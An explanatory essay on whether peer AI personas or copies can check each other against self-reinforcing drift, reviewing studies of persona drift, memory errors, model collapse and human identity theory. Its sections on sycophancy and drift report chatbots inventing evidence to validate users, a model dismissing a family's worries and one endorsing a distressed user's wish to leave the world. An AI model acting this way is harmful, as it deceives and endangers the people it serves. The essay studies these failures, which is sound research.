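# Social anchoring among AI minds as a safeguard against self-reinforcing drift

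## What social anchoring claims and what its critics reply

In social anchoring, the responses of others keep a mind's beliefs and identity stable. (It is unrelated to the "anchoring bias" of psychology, in which the first number a person sees sways their estimate.) Proponents suggest it as a safeguard for AI systems that take their own outputs as input, because such systems can drift further and further from where they started. Several AI personalities running on one model might notice this drift in each other and correct it, as friends and colleagues do. Critics reply that these personalities come from the same training, so they will tend to agree with the mistakes they are supposed to catch.

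An imagined case illustrates the disagreement. An AI model playing a careful cataloguer spends a week checking a museum's catalogue, keeping notes that it rereads every morning. On Monday it finds the same misspelling in two entries and notes that one forger may have written both. On Tuesday it treats this guess as a finding. By Thursday it counts the entries without a misspelling as signs of the forger's skill, and on Friday it describes itself in the notes as an investigator. That afternoon a second personality on the same model, a sceptical editor, opens the notes. The editor may ask why anyone should believe in the forger, or it may find the story rather convincing and add a clue of its own.

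### The terms

The *substrate* here is the trained model, which is one set of weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model then uses to produce text. A *persona* is a character with stable traits, beliefs and manner that a model takes on through training or prompting, so the cataloguer and the editor are two personas on one substrate. A *copy* is a separate running instance of the same model, with its own conversation history. Two copies may have the same persona or different ones. A *peer* is another persona or copy that an AI interacts with on equal terms, so a supervisor who can overrule the AI is not a peer.

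One set of weights can carry several characters because of how developers build chat assistants. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity and self-models in AI systems, explains that developers first train a model to predict text of every kind, then train it further to predict how one particular character would respond. The predictor and the character remain partly distinct after this further training. Someone talking to an AI may therefore be talking to any of several things, and the paper lists the weights, the character, the single conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, the succession of related models, and all the running instances as a collective. A character also need not belong to one set of weights. The cataloguer could in principle move to another company's model and keep its manner.

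*Drift* is a gradual movement of a model's beliefs, values or self-description away from a stated reference point. Without the reference point nobody could tell drift from learning, since the museum might really have a forger. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long report on whether advanced AI could hold an institution's values fixed for millions of years, runs into this difficulty and offers three grounds for suspicion:

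- The new view plainly contradicts the values as someone first wrote them down.
- A less-informed version of the same system hears a faithful summary of the new view and is confident that it breaks a rule which that version never wanted broken.
- The conclusion depends on something that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order in which the arguments arrived.

The cataloguer fails at least the last of these. If it had read a few hundred clean entries before the two misspelt ones, it would probably have attributed the misspellings to a tired typist.

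Its week is also an example of *self-reinforcement*, a loop in which a deviation produces outputs that make the next one larger. The loop is *runaway* when nothing in it stops the growth.

A *shared prior* is the set of expectations and biases that peers have in common because they learned from the same data in the same way. Any deviation in a group of peers combines *individual drift*, which is peculiar to one of them, with *common drift*, which all of them have at once.

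### Three ways to give an AI company

"Several personalities on one model" can describe quite different set-ups, and the case for anchoring is stronger in some than in others.

The arrangement that uses the fewest resources has a single copy write both the cataloguer and the editor in one running text. The editor has no history of its own. It knows only what the cataloguer wrote about the catalogue, and its part continues a document already full of mentions of the forger. *The Artificial Self* gives a reason to worry about this. A human brain receives nearly all its data from one body and is built to separate the effects of its own actions from what comes from outside. A language model learned from text by all kinds of writers and has to infer which character is speaking from the text in front of it. It also shifts towards a persona that suits the conversation, far more than people do.

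Separate copies with separate histories are closer to what people usually mean by company. In this version of the example, the editor is another copy that spent the week on shipping records and has not seen the theory before. It has the same weights as the cataloguer but different evidence. The forger has not altered those weights, so operators can remove his influence by clearing the cataloguer's notes and restarting it.

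When operators train copies on each other's outputs, one copy's drift can enter the weights and spread to all of them. Clearing a conversation does not remove it, and a copy that later checks for drift starts out partly persuaded. Something similar already happens between generations of models. *The Artificial Self* mentions that later AI systems, having learned partly from the outputs of earlier ones, tend to claim wrongly that they are ChatGPT.

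### The argument for anchoring

Laid out as premises, the argument is short.

1. A mind left alone amplifies its own deviations.
2. Other people keep a person's beliefs and identity steady.
3. Peers with different histories can do the same for an AI.
4. Therefore company is a safeguard against self-reinforcing drift.

*The Artificial Self* points out that social surroundings and legal structures continuously shape a person's sense of being someone, whereas AI systems receive scattered and sometimes incoherent messages about what they are. Part of the appeal of social anchoring is that the company of other AI minds would provide some of the support that AI systems seem to lack.

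The premise about people needs a qualification, though, whatever the human evidence shows. *AGI and Lock-in* lists social pressure among the ordinary causes of change in human values, along with hunger, ageing and new arguments. Other people pull a person back towards some point, but not necessarily the one where that person began. So the premise supports only a certain kind of company, and anyone making the argument has to specify which kind.

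Social anchoring depends mainly on the claim that a different history makes a peer different enough to guard against drift. The closest earlier statement of this idea is a procedure in *AGI and Lock-in*. When an institution faces a novel or high-stakes decision, it starts several fresh copies of an AI system that holds the original values. It briefs each copy differently, presenting the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies also advise on how to brief the others, and then all of them discuss what to do. For value drift that is "effectively random", the report adds a simpler method in which many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the question independently and the majority decides.

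A majority vote among copies is attractive because it can correct individual mistakes. If each of five copies gets a certain kind of question wrong one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong less than one time in a hundred. But if the same questions trip up all five, the majority will be wrong one time in ten, as often as a single copy, and the vote will make the wrong answers look unanimous.

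### The reply

The critics' argument starts from that last possibility.

1. Correction needs a difference of view: a peer can only point out a fault that it does not share.
2. One training gives one set of blind spots.
3. Therefore agreement among peers with one training is weak evidence that they are right.

Some models mistake themselves for ChatGPT. If someone asked five copies of such a model to check that claim, all five might well confirm it, and every confirmation would come from the same training data. This problem is called *error correlation*, the degree to which two models are wrong on the same questions beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The critics conclude that such a group needs an *outside anchor*, a source of correction that does not depend on the group's own state: test results, the physical world, people, or a model that someone else trained independently.

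*AGI and Lock-in* concedes part of this. It discusses AI systems that test other AI systems for loyalty, and notes that a tester may drift too, since it has to look at the same information that corrupted the system it is testing. The hope is that a few testers would suspect what had happened without succumbing, and would raise the alarm so that the institution could reset all the systems. This requires at least one tester to resist, and there may be none if the corrupting argument works on any copy of the model.

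Still, the critics' conclusion applies only to agreement. The editor's approval of the notes gives the museum little information, but an objection deserves a hearing whatever training the two AIs share, perhaps even more so because they disagree despite that training.

A shared prior is also what makes a fresh copy of the model useful as a judge. The copy still has the dispositions that the cataloguer had on Monday morning, so it is a fair stand-in for the reference point. But it also has the cataloguer's weaknesses. If training left the model prone to seeing hidden patterns, the fresh copy doesn't yet believe in the forger but could come to believe in him the same way. How much the two sides really disagree therefore depends on how much of the drift in AI systems actually comes from their separate histories and how much from tendencies that every copy shares.

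### Where the ideas come from

Both arguments have roots in older thought experiments about human minds running as software, either in very many copies or for a very long time.

Carl Shulman considered groups of copies in a 2010 paper on brain emulations, which are software reproductions of individual human brains. Copies of one saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties, which their operators can test exhaustively. Differing experiences might later change the copies' values, and Shulman answered that the members of such a group could consent to deletion after a limited time. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying that a fresh copy of the same saved state then replaces each one after a short period of work.

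Resetting is the main alternative to company as a remedy for drift. It treats differing experience as the danger, while the argument for anchoring holds that such experience makes a peer worth consulting. Both can be true, since the editor's week among the shipping records might help correct one of the cataloguer's odd beliefs and leave the editor with another. Resetting removes the experience that could correct a belief along with the experience that distorted it, as well as whatever the copy had learned about its job. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with competent action in the world. It also warns that frequent resetting would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

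The long-running mind comes from *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about how to specify a goal for a powerful AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining good values through a process that would find them, so that nobody has to write them down. In Christiano's version, the process is a simulated person with great resources and a great deal of time to think, and the AI adopts whatever values that person settles on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but it illustrates the problem of drift clearly because the AI's values depend entirely on where one mind ends up after reflecting for so long.

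*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay, objects that the outcome could depend strongly on each decision about what to include in the simulation, because the model would run for hundreds of subjective years. If so, the decision about whether to give the person anyone to talk to could matter a lot. *Human Minds are Fragile*, a forum post, argues that very small physical changes to a brain can transform a person's moral intuitions, so a slightly faulty simulation might reach strange conclusions. A reply under the post, apparently by Christiano, doubts that this fragility matters much and describes the core of the scheme as seeing what a person would do in a "favorable" environment. Such an environment would presumably include sensible companions, but the thought experiment cannot settle whether they would have to be other people or could be more copies of the same person.

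The essay *varieties of doom* discusses CelestAI, a fictional AI that surrounds a person with a social circle made up entirely of CelestAI in disguise, so the person has plenty of company but only one other point of view. Personas on a single substrate are a milder case, since nobody need be directing them. But *The Artificial Self* raises the possibility that instances of one persona might come to understand themselves as a collective, in which case the editor and the cataloguer would hardly be checking each other.

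### What peer correction requires

Five things have to go right for the editor to bring the cataloguer back. If each had an independent 80% chance of going right, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

1. *The peer differs.* The editor must lack the cataloguer's error, and it must also lack the leaning that would lead it into the same error once it reads the notes.
2. *It notices.* A difference in view is useless if the editor skims past the weak step. The forger theory is worst at its beginning, in Monday's jotting, and by Friday several days of tidy reasoning cover it up.
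3. *It speaks.* An editor that doubts the theory and politely praises the thoroughness of the notes has corrected nothing.
4. *The other heeds it, and for good reasons.* The cataloguer should give way because the objection is sound. A cataloguer that gives way to any firm objection would also have dropped a true belief, and it will take up the next false one just as readily.
5. *The group does not drift together.* Peers that respond to one another can become an *echo chamber*, a group whose members hear mostly their own views returned and grow surer of them without new evidence. The editor might talk the cataloguer out of the forger, and the two might then spend a month persuading each other that the museum's founder wrote the entries in code. Each message in that month could read like careful mutual criticism.

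## How a deviation in one model feeds on itself

The cataloguer's theory grew because each day's notes became the next day's reading. A language model can likewise take in its own output, in three ways. In the *context loop*, what it writes becomes part of its next input within one conversation. In the *memory loop*, it carries notes from one session into the next. In the *training loop*, developers train it on its own outputs or judgements, and the deviation passes into the weights.

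Each round of a loop multiplies the deviation by 1 + g, where g is the *loop gain*. If nothing else is pushing, the deviation grows when the gain is positive and shrinks back toward the default when it is negative. Over ten rounds, a gain of +0.1 increases a deviation to about 2.6 times its original size, while a gain of −0.1 reduces it to about a third. If something pushes by one unit every round and the gain is −0.1, the deviation settles at ten units, where the push and the return cancel out. So a model can stay far from its default without any runaway, and it would come back if the push stopped.

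### The context loop

A language model generates each fragment of text from everything in the conversation so far, including its own replies, so a deviation in one reply can influence the next. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so this feedback ends when the conversation does. Until then, the main limits on the deviation's growth are the habits the model acquired in training and any new material that people or tools add.

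*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, now mostly of historical interest, in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of chat with another copy of itself. Li and colleagues attributed the drift to the model's declining attention to its opening instructions as the conversation grew. On that account, the drift came from a weakening pull back towards the persona, not from the deviation amplifying itself.

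Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, made more detailed measurements on three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and leviathan, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. Subtracting the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant manner gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default persona. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end changed how the models described themselves. Qwen, playing an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

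The researchers then had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near their default when the subject was coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI.

To find the cause of the drift, Lu and colleagues tried to predict each reply's position from the user message just before it. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. If so, the model's own deviation largely disappears between replies (a strongly negative gain), and the drift comes from users who keep pushing the model. This evidence is indirect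 because neither calculation used the model's previous position as a predictor. Users also respond to what the model writes, so its deviation may partly sustain itself through their messages.

One conversation with Qwen shows this return. The first message told the model to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and its replies moved far from the assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought them back. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. A peer could perhaps help the cataloguer in the same way, by giving it an ordinary entry to check instead of arguing about the forger. That might restore the cataloguer's manner, but the theory would still be in the notes.

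The same subjects caused drift in all three models, which come from different developers, so the models share this susceptibility. But how far one copy has drifted depends on what it has been discussing. A copy that has just finished a coding task would probably be close to the default, at least until it read the conversation it was supposed to correct. None of the three was a frontier model or had reasoning training, so newer systems may behave differently.

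A single instruction can also change how a model describes itself. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to focus on their own focus and to "continuously feed output back into input". After each model wrote one continuation, they asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. They ran 50 trials per model in each condition. After the self-focus instruction, five of the models reported an experience every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% of trials and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66%. With no opening prompt, or after a similar prompt about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, six of the seven almost never reported one.

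The seventh model, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial even without an opening prompt. The self-referential prompt therefore produced no measurable departure from its default, whereas the prompt about consciousness lowered the rate to 22%. For the other models, the experiment shows a large shift but not whether it grows over successive rounds, because each trial had only one continuation before the question. Measuring growth would require asking the same question after one, five and twenty rounds. The paper leaves open whether the reports are true.

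Successive paraphrasing comes closer to a pure context loop, since after the first rewrite the model has only its own last version to work on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models rewrite English sentences 15 times in a row. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier, rather than moving steadily further from the original. A sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, ended up alternating between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection" against the majority.

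On a scale where 1 means every version is identical to the one two rounds before, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. As the rounds went on, the models also became more certain of their next version and produced fewer alternatives. Rotating among four models from three developers did not break the cycle. The loop reinforced certain habits of phrasing until almost no other wordings remained, and it then kept repeating the same ones. However, a paraphraser is instructed to preserve the meaning, a constraint the cataloguer does not have. Ko and Geiping also mention work by Tacheny (2026) in which prompt design strongly influenced whether a repeated process narrowed or kept exploring.

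### The memory loop

In the memory loop, an AI system acts on what it stored earlier, either plain records of what it did or summaries and rules it drew from them. Its new behaviour then leaves new records. Forgetting, deletion and task results can all limit how much an error grows.

Summarising can introduce errors. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored knowledge can move away from the truth as a system condenses it again and again, losing some detail each time. A summary could easily drop the word "may" from Monday's note about the forger, for example. False claims can then survive because the system inherits them each time it rewrites its memory, which *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias". Records of past work can also perpetuate errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), an agent retrieves a faulty record as an example to follow,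 makes a related mistake in the current task and then stores that attempt as another example.

These accounts explain how an error could persist or spread, but not whether it grows. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in the third turn of each 15-turn conversation. Compared with matched conversations that received the correct statement, the error raised the share of replies containing the falsehood in the next turn by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo3-7B. By the twelfth turn after the error, these increases had fallen to 4 and 7 points. On average, the effect shrank by about a fifth per turn, which is a gain of roughly −0.2.

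Part of this decline occurred only because the conversation had moved on. The researchers could still elicit the error by asking directly about the planted fact, even after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. A memory that the system rewrote after every turn gradually lost the error, while one that stored each exchange separately retained it. In a further test with Qwen, the researchers intervened three turns after planting the error. Restoring the correct memory removed 70% of the remaining effect, restoring the conversation removed 28%, and doing both removed 98%. The editor would therefore do better to correct the cataloguer's notes than just to talk it out of the theory.

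Deleting a false note may not be enough, because an agent can infer the same bad rule again from the record of actions that the rule influenced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. If the cataloguer threw away its theory about a forger but kept a list of "suspicious" entries, it could soon arrive at the same theory again.

Researchers tested whether agents benefit from storing the rules they draw from experience. The agents did household, shopping and science tasks over ten rounds of work and memory updates. Some stored the rules, while others used them once and discarded them, keeping only the records. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of new household tasks when it discarded the rules and 26.7% when it kept them. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which completed 96.0% when it discarded them and 92.7% when it kept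 them. When Llama stored both records and rules, its performance declined in the later rounds, most of all on the science tasks. We would expect this decline from a positive gain, but it could have other causes. The researchers found associations between old and new rules that are consistent with error reproduction, but they do not claim that errors must multiply.

### The training loop

The training loop updates the model's weights using the model's own outputs or its ratings of them. The main limits on a deviation's growth are data from other sources and checks that do not depend on the model's judgment.

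Learning from one's own judgements can produce a positive gain. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers mention a hidden forger. The model also grades the answers, and its grading favours forgers, so an answer that mentions one is twice as likely to enter the next training set. The forger then appears in 18% of the training examples. If the retrained model copies that proportion and grades in the same way, the share rises to 31% in the next round and 47% in the one after. The growth slows as the share approaches 100%, but nothing in the procedure reverses it, although a grader that checked the museum's records could.

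Research on *model collapse* studies what happens when developers repeatedly train models on text that models wrote. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou summarise the finding that such models may reproduce the variety and proportions of the original data less accurately. They cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who propose avoiding this by accumulating real and synthetic data together. Model collapse concerns the quality and range of a model's output, so it is only indirect evidence about personality or values. Developers can also train a model on people's judgements, but users tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

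### How an agreeable partner raises the gain

A chatbot that leans towards validating what the user says is *sycophantic*. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how such a chatbot could lead a person into false certainty. The paper begins with Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was living in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

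The user in the model updates her beliefs correctly, except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial. She wants to know which of two claims is true and starts at 50:50. Each round has four steps.

1. She states an opinion. If she is 60% sure of the false claim, she states that claim with a probability of 60%.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which favours the true claim with a probability of 60%.
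3. The chatbot either reports one of them at random or, if it is being sycophantic, reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to invent it.
4. She updates her belief as if the report were a random and truthful one.

Each report multiplies the odds of one claim by 1.5, so a claim needs a lead of twelve reports before the user is 99% sure of it. Suppose the false claim leads by one report, which makes her 60% sure of it. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, the lead has a 60% chance of growing by one and a 40% chance of shrinking by one. On average it grows from 1 to 1.2, a gain of 0.2. An impartial chatbot chooses its evidence without regard to what she said, so her opinion doesn't come back to her as evidence and the gain is zero.

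When the chatbot is only sometimes sycophantic, real evidence works against the effect of its sycophantic replies. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues (2025), who found that 50% to 70% of replies were sycophantic across a range of frontier models. With Chandra and colleagues' settings and a share of 50%, the two effects balance when the user is 60% sure of the false claim. Above that level, each round makes her more confident in it on average.

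The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with an always sycophantic one. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic 10% of the time raised the rate significantly. For comparison, they simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some users, but at every level it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did, so the feedback adds to the harm done by false reports alone.

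Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. The first was to limit the chatbot to true evidence, though it could still choose the pieces that suited the user. The second was to make users aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, which made them much harder to mislead, particularly when the flattery was frequent enough to notice. Moderate sycophancy still raised the rate of false certainty, even with both remedies in place.

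The mathematics doesn't require the partner to be a chatbot or the user to be human. The sceptical editor could make the cataloguer's theory worse by picking genuine shipping records that happen to fit it. The editor's different history would then provide more material for agreeing with the cataloguer.

The model covers only half of the spiral, because its chatbot has no persona or beliefs that could change. Lu and colleagues give an example of a chatbot that does change. In their test conversation about AI consciousness, the user kept pressing Qwen to admit that it was more than a pattern-matcher, and its replies moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis. By the end, Qwen was calling the user a pioneer and dismissing the family's worries. In a conversation like this, the user and the chatbot can each influence the other.

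### Whether any of this is runaway

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest direct evidence against runaway drift in conversation. It compared three open models with GPT-4.1, the reference point, by measuring how much their probabilities for possible next words differed from GPT-4.1's. In one task, a model had to keep its answers formal and in exactly three bullet points for eight turns while the user asked for anecdotes and a chattier tone. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline.

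The gap from GPT-4.1 fluctuated around a steady level instead of continuing to widen. When it was large, it tended to shrink on the next turn, which the researchers interpreted as a restoring force, or negative gain. Reminding the model of its goal also helped. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, it lowered the estimated level at which the gap would settle from 20.4 to 17.6.

Some of the apparent restoring force may be noise, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one by chance alone. GPT-4.1 also read the same conversation as the model it was judging. If the conversation moved both models in the same direction, the gap between them would stay the same and their shared drift would not show up in the measurement. The conversations were also short, and a loop that stays steady for eight turns may not stay steady for hundreds.

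Still, none of these experiments has shown a loop that grows without limit. The wording of the paraphrases settled into a cycle, and the planted errors faded from replies. The worst memory results cannot establish unlimited growth either, because they came from ten rounds of work and a success rate cannot fall below zero. The closest case to a runaway is the always-sycophantic chatbot in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. No real evidence reaches the user, and one claim's lead over the other can keep growing for as long as the user and chatbot talk. Even there, the lead can grow by at most one report per round, so the gain shrinks towards zero as the lead increases.

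Drift can be dangerous even when it has a limit. In another of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, Llama began with cautious offers of help and ended by endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The researchers could prevent this by setting a floor on the model's position along the Assistant Axis and correcting its activations whenever they fell below it, which doesn't require a peer or anyone else to notice the problem. The same technique reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a malicious persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

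## How other people hold human identity and belief in place

Lu and colleagues could pull Llama back towards its default because they had a fixed reference point and could directly measure how far the model had moved from it. Some sociologists believe that people also have a reference point, a picture of who they are, but depend on others to learn how far they have moved from it. If so, other people can steady someone only to the extent that they can see how far that person has moved.

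### A thermostat for the self

The sociologists Peter Burke and Jan Stets developed *identity control theory*, in which a person regulates their identity much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. In *Identity Theory*, Stets and Serpe describe a loop with five parts: a standard, a perception, a comparison, an emotion and an action. A teacher who thinks of herself as fairly strict might go through one cycle like this.

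1. Her standard is 7 on a scale from 0 (lenient) to 10 (strict).
2. A colleague jokes that pupils enjoy her lessons because she lets them do as they please. She concludes that he sees her as a 4. Identity theorists call this a *reflected appraisal*, and it may differ from what he really thinks.
3. She compares the two numbers, usually without being aware of it, and finds a gap of 3.
4. The gap makes her feel bad. If he saw her as a 10 she would feel just as bad, because the size of the gap matters and its direction does not.
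5. She hands out a detention and mentions it in the staff room. Her colleague teases her for being harsh, the reflected appraisal rises to 6, and the next cycle starts with a gap of 1.

The gap has shrunk to a third of its size, a loop gain of about −0.67. *Identities, Events, and Moods* (2004) describes step 5 as counteracting a disturbance. Stets and Burke (2005), in *New Directions in Identity Control Theory*, hypothesise that the emotion also depends partly on the relative power and status of the people involved, so the same joke from the head teacher might produce a different feeling.

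One study followed newly married couples in Washington State for two years. When spouses confirmed each other's view of themselves as husband or wife, love, trust, commitment and self-esteem increased. A lack of confirmation led to distress. In a laboratory experiment that gave people a chance to cheat on a test, participants felt bad if they thought others saw them as either less or more moral than their own standard. These results support steps 2 to 4 quite well, but they are less direct evidence that the loop keeps a person's identity stable over decades.

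The loop also preserves whatever standard the person has. If the teacher slowly came to think of herself as a 9, the same process would lead her to push her colleagues to treat her as a 9. Her sense of how they see her also depends on her own interpretation. Stets and Serpe point out that people may ignore, distort or reject what others tell them, and that others may pass on only the flattering part. By Friday the cataloguer's notes describe it as an investigator. If it worked as the theory supposes people do, it would now try to get the editor to treat it as one.

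### Why people look for confirmation

People can also keep a self-view in place by choosing their company. William Swann, the psychologist who developed *self-verification theory*, argues that people prefer partners who see them as they see themselves, even if that view is negative. In a study Swann recounts in *The self and identity negotiation*, participants chose whether to meet someone who had a favourable or an unfavourable impression of them. They preferred the evaluator who shared their self-view, so people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one. Swann also asked married people to rate their spouses, and those with low self-esteem felt closer to partners who rated them negatively, according to UT News' *Work of psychologist featured in Washington Post* (2007).

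Swann, Pelham and Krull found in three studies that people, including those with low self-esteem, would rather hear about their strengths than their weaknesses. But when people did ask about a weakness, they asked for unfavourable feedback, whatever their overall self-esteem. The preference for feedback that confirms a negative self-view seems to require some thought. When Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert (1990) made participants choose an evaluator quickly, or while rehearsing a phone number, even those with negative self-views picked the favourable one.

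Swann's explanation is that life is more predictable around people whose expectations are realistic. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, considers the evidence for the theory "weak and circumstantial". A person who picks the critical evaluator may want to hear from whoever seems to be right, not to protect an identity. The result for stability would be much the same either way. Someone with an unfairly low opinion of themselves would end up among people who share it, which could hinder recovery from depression.

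*Shared reality theory*, which the psychologists Curtis Hardin and Tory Higgins set out in 1996, extends the idea from identity to belief. People share a view of the world both to connect with one another and to understand things, according to Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021). When someone else shares a person's feeling or belief, it begins to seem like a fact about the world rather than a private impression.

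Masi and colleagues (2026) found that people's impressions of an applicant became stronger when an unfamiliar partner briefly confirmed them, even though the partner added only agreement. The confirmation worked mainly by making people's judgements more consistent, so that they credited the applicants they had chosen with traits that suited the choice. The research comprised four experiments with 1,342 participants (Masi, 2026).

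Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) trace part of this theory to the psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued in 1950 that people experience their opinions as valid when sufficiently similar people share them. But similarity also makes agreement less informative. If an AI mind responded to its own copies as Festinger thought people respond to their peers, it would find their agreement especially reassuring, even though that agreement would be the weakest evidence that it was right.

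### When the company goes away

If people rely on others to keep their identity and beliefs stable, isolation should let both drift. Solitary confinement is a poor test of this, though it seems like an obvious one.

In 1983, the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian published an influential account of 14 prisoners in isolation at Walpole, a Massachusetts prison. They described panic, hallucinations, confused thinking and a growing suspicion of others. They were also suing over their conditions, so they were not a random sample and had a stake in the findings. In 2010, Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues reported on roughly 250 men in Colorado prisons who had answered repeated questionnaires over a year. The isolated prisoners had more psychological symptoms than the others at the start, but on average they did not get worse faster, and some improved. Critics objected that prisoners may hide symptoms on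 a questionnaire and that some men in the comparison group had also spent time in isolation.

Selection affects nearly all research on isolation in prisons. Prisons isolate people who are violent, in danger or already mentally ill, so isolated prisoners may have differed from other prisoners before they were isolated. Isolation also takes away exercise, variety and control over daily life as well as conversation, so even a perfectly matched comparison would not show the separate effect of losing other people's responses. And symptom counts are a poor measure of whether someone's beliefs or sense of self have changed. Prolonged isolation may well be very harmful, but these studies cannot show that the harm comes from having nobody there to correct the prisoner.

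### When groups reason better than their members

The evidence that other people can correct a specific mistake is much better. In the Wason selection task, a standard reasoning puzzle, a person sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

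When Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the task to students, about 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 70% to 80% of those who discussed it in small groups. Later experiments found smaller differences, with 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solving it in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), and 20% and 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

Some of Moshman and Geil's groups probably reached an answer that none of their members would have found alone. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group of six will contain a solver only about 43% of the time, too rarely to explain how well the groups did. In the 2016 result, one member could have known the answer and the others gone along with it, because at 20% a group of four would contain a solver 59% of the time. In either case the others have to recognise a good argument when they hear it. Trouche and colleagues (2014) tested this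 with a different logic problem and found that the exchange of arguments explained most of the groups' advantage, while the confidence of individual members explained little.

The task suits groups particularly well because anyone can check the decisive argument on the spot, whereas nobody can prove that a guess about a quantity is right. Isch and Centola (2026), in *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias*, ran a preregistered experiment (one whose plan the researchers publish in advance) with 1,600 people in 40 groups. The "anchoring" in the title is a bias in estimating numbers, not social anchoring.

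The Annenberg School for Communication's *Social Networks Outsmart Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment in which participants saw a photograph of 246 pennies. Before guessing the number, they had to say whether it was above or below an arbitrary figure, either 118 or 353. Without such a figure, the median guess was 185. The low figure was a harmful anchor that reduced the median to 141, and the high figure was a helpful one that raised it to 200. Participants could then revise their guesses, some after seeing their peers' guesses and others without any new information.

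People in the networks reduced their errors by 22%. Those who had seen the harmful figure moved away from it, and those who had seen the helpful one moved further in its direction. People who worked alone neither improved nor got worse, whereas the argument for social anchoring assumes that a mind left alone amplifies its own deviations.

This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that peers with a common error can help each other, but it needs an explanation. Damon Centola attributes the improvement to errors cancelling out. Errors in opposite directions do cancel, but an anchor pushes everyone the same way, so its effect should survive averaging. The distribution of the guesses may explain the improvement. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) note that most people guess low while a few guess very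 high. Imagine five guesses of 100, 120, 141, 200 and 400. The median is 141 but the mean is 192, so if everyone moved halfway towards the mean, the median would rise to 167. The group would come closer to the truth even though most of its members had started far below it. Isch and Centola also suggest a psychological mechanism, since participants with more confidence in others tended to be more accurate.

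A group can't always count on such luck. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) cite earlier research in which sharing randomly chosen estimates did not reduce people's tendency to underestimate large quantities. They therefore tested sharing deliberately biased estimates, a method that requires prior knowledge, from outside the group, of how far people underestimate.

How evenly influence is spread also matters. Almaatouq and colleagues write a group's final estimate as ωa + (1 − ω)m, where a is the first guess of one influential member, m is the average of all the first guesses, and ω is that member's extra influence, from 0 to 1. They then reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. Groups made smaller errors with evenly spread influence when the first guesses followed a bell curve, but with more concentrated influence when the guesses had a long tail. A few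 extreme guesses can shift an average a long way, while an influential member picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them.

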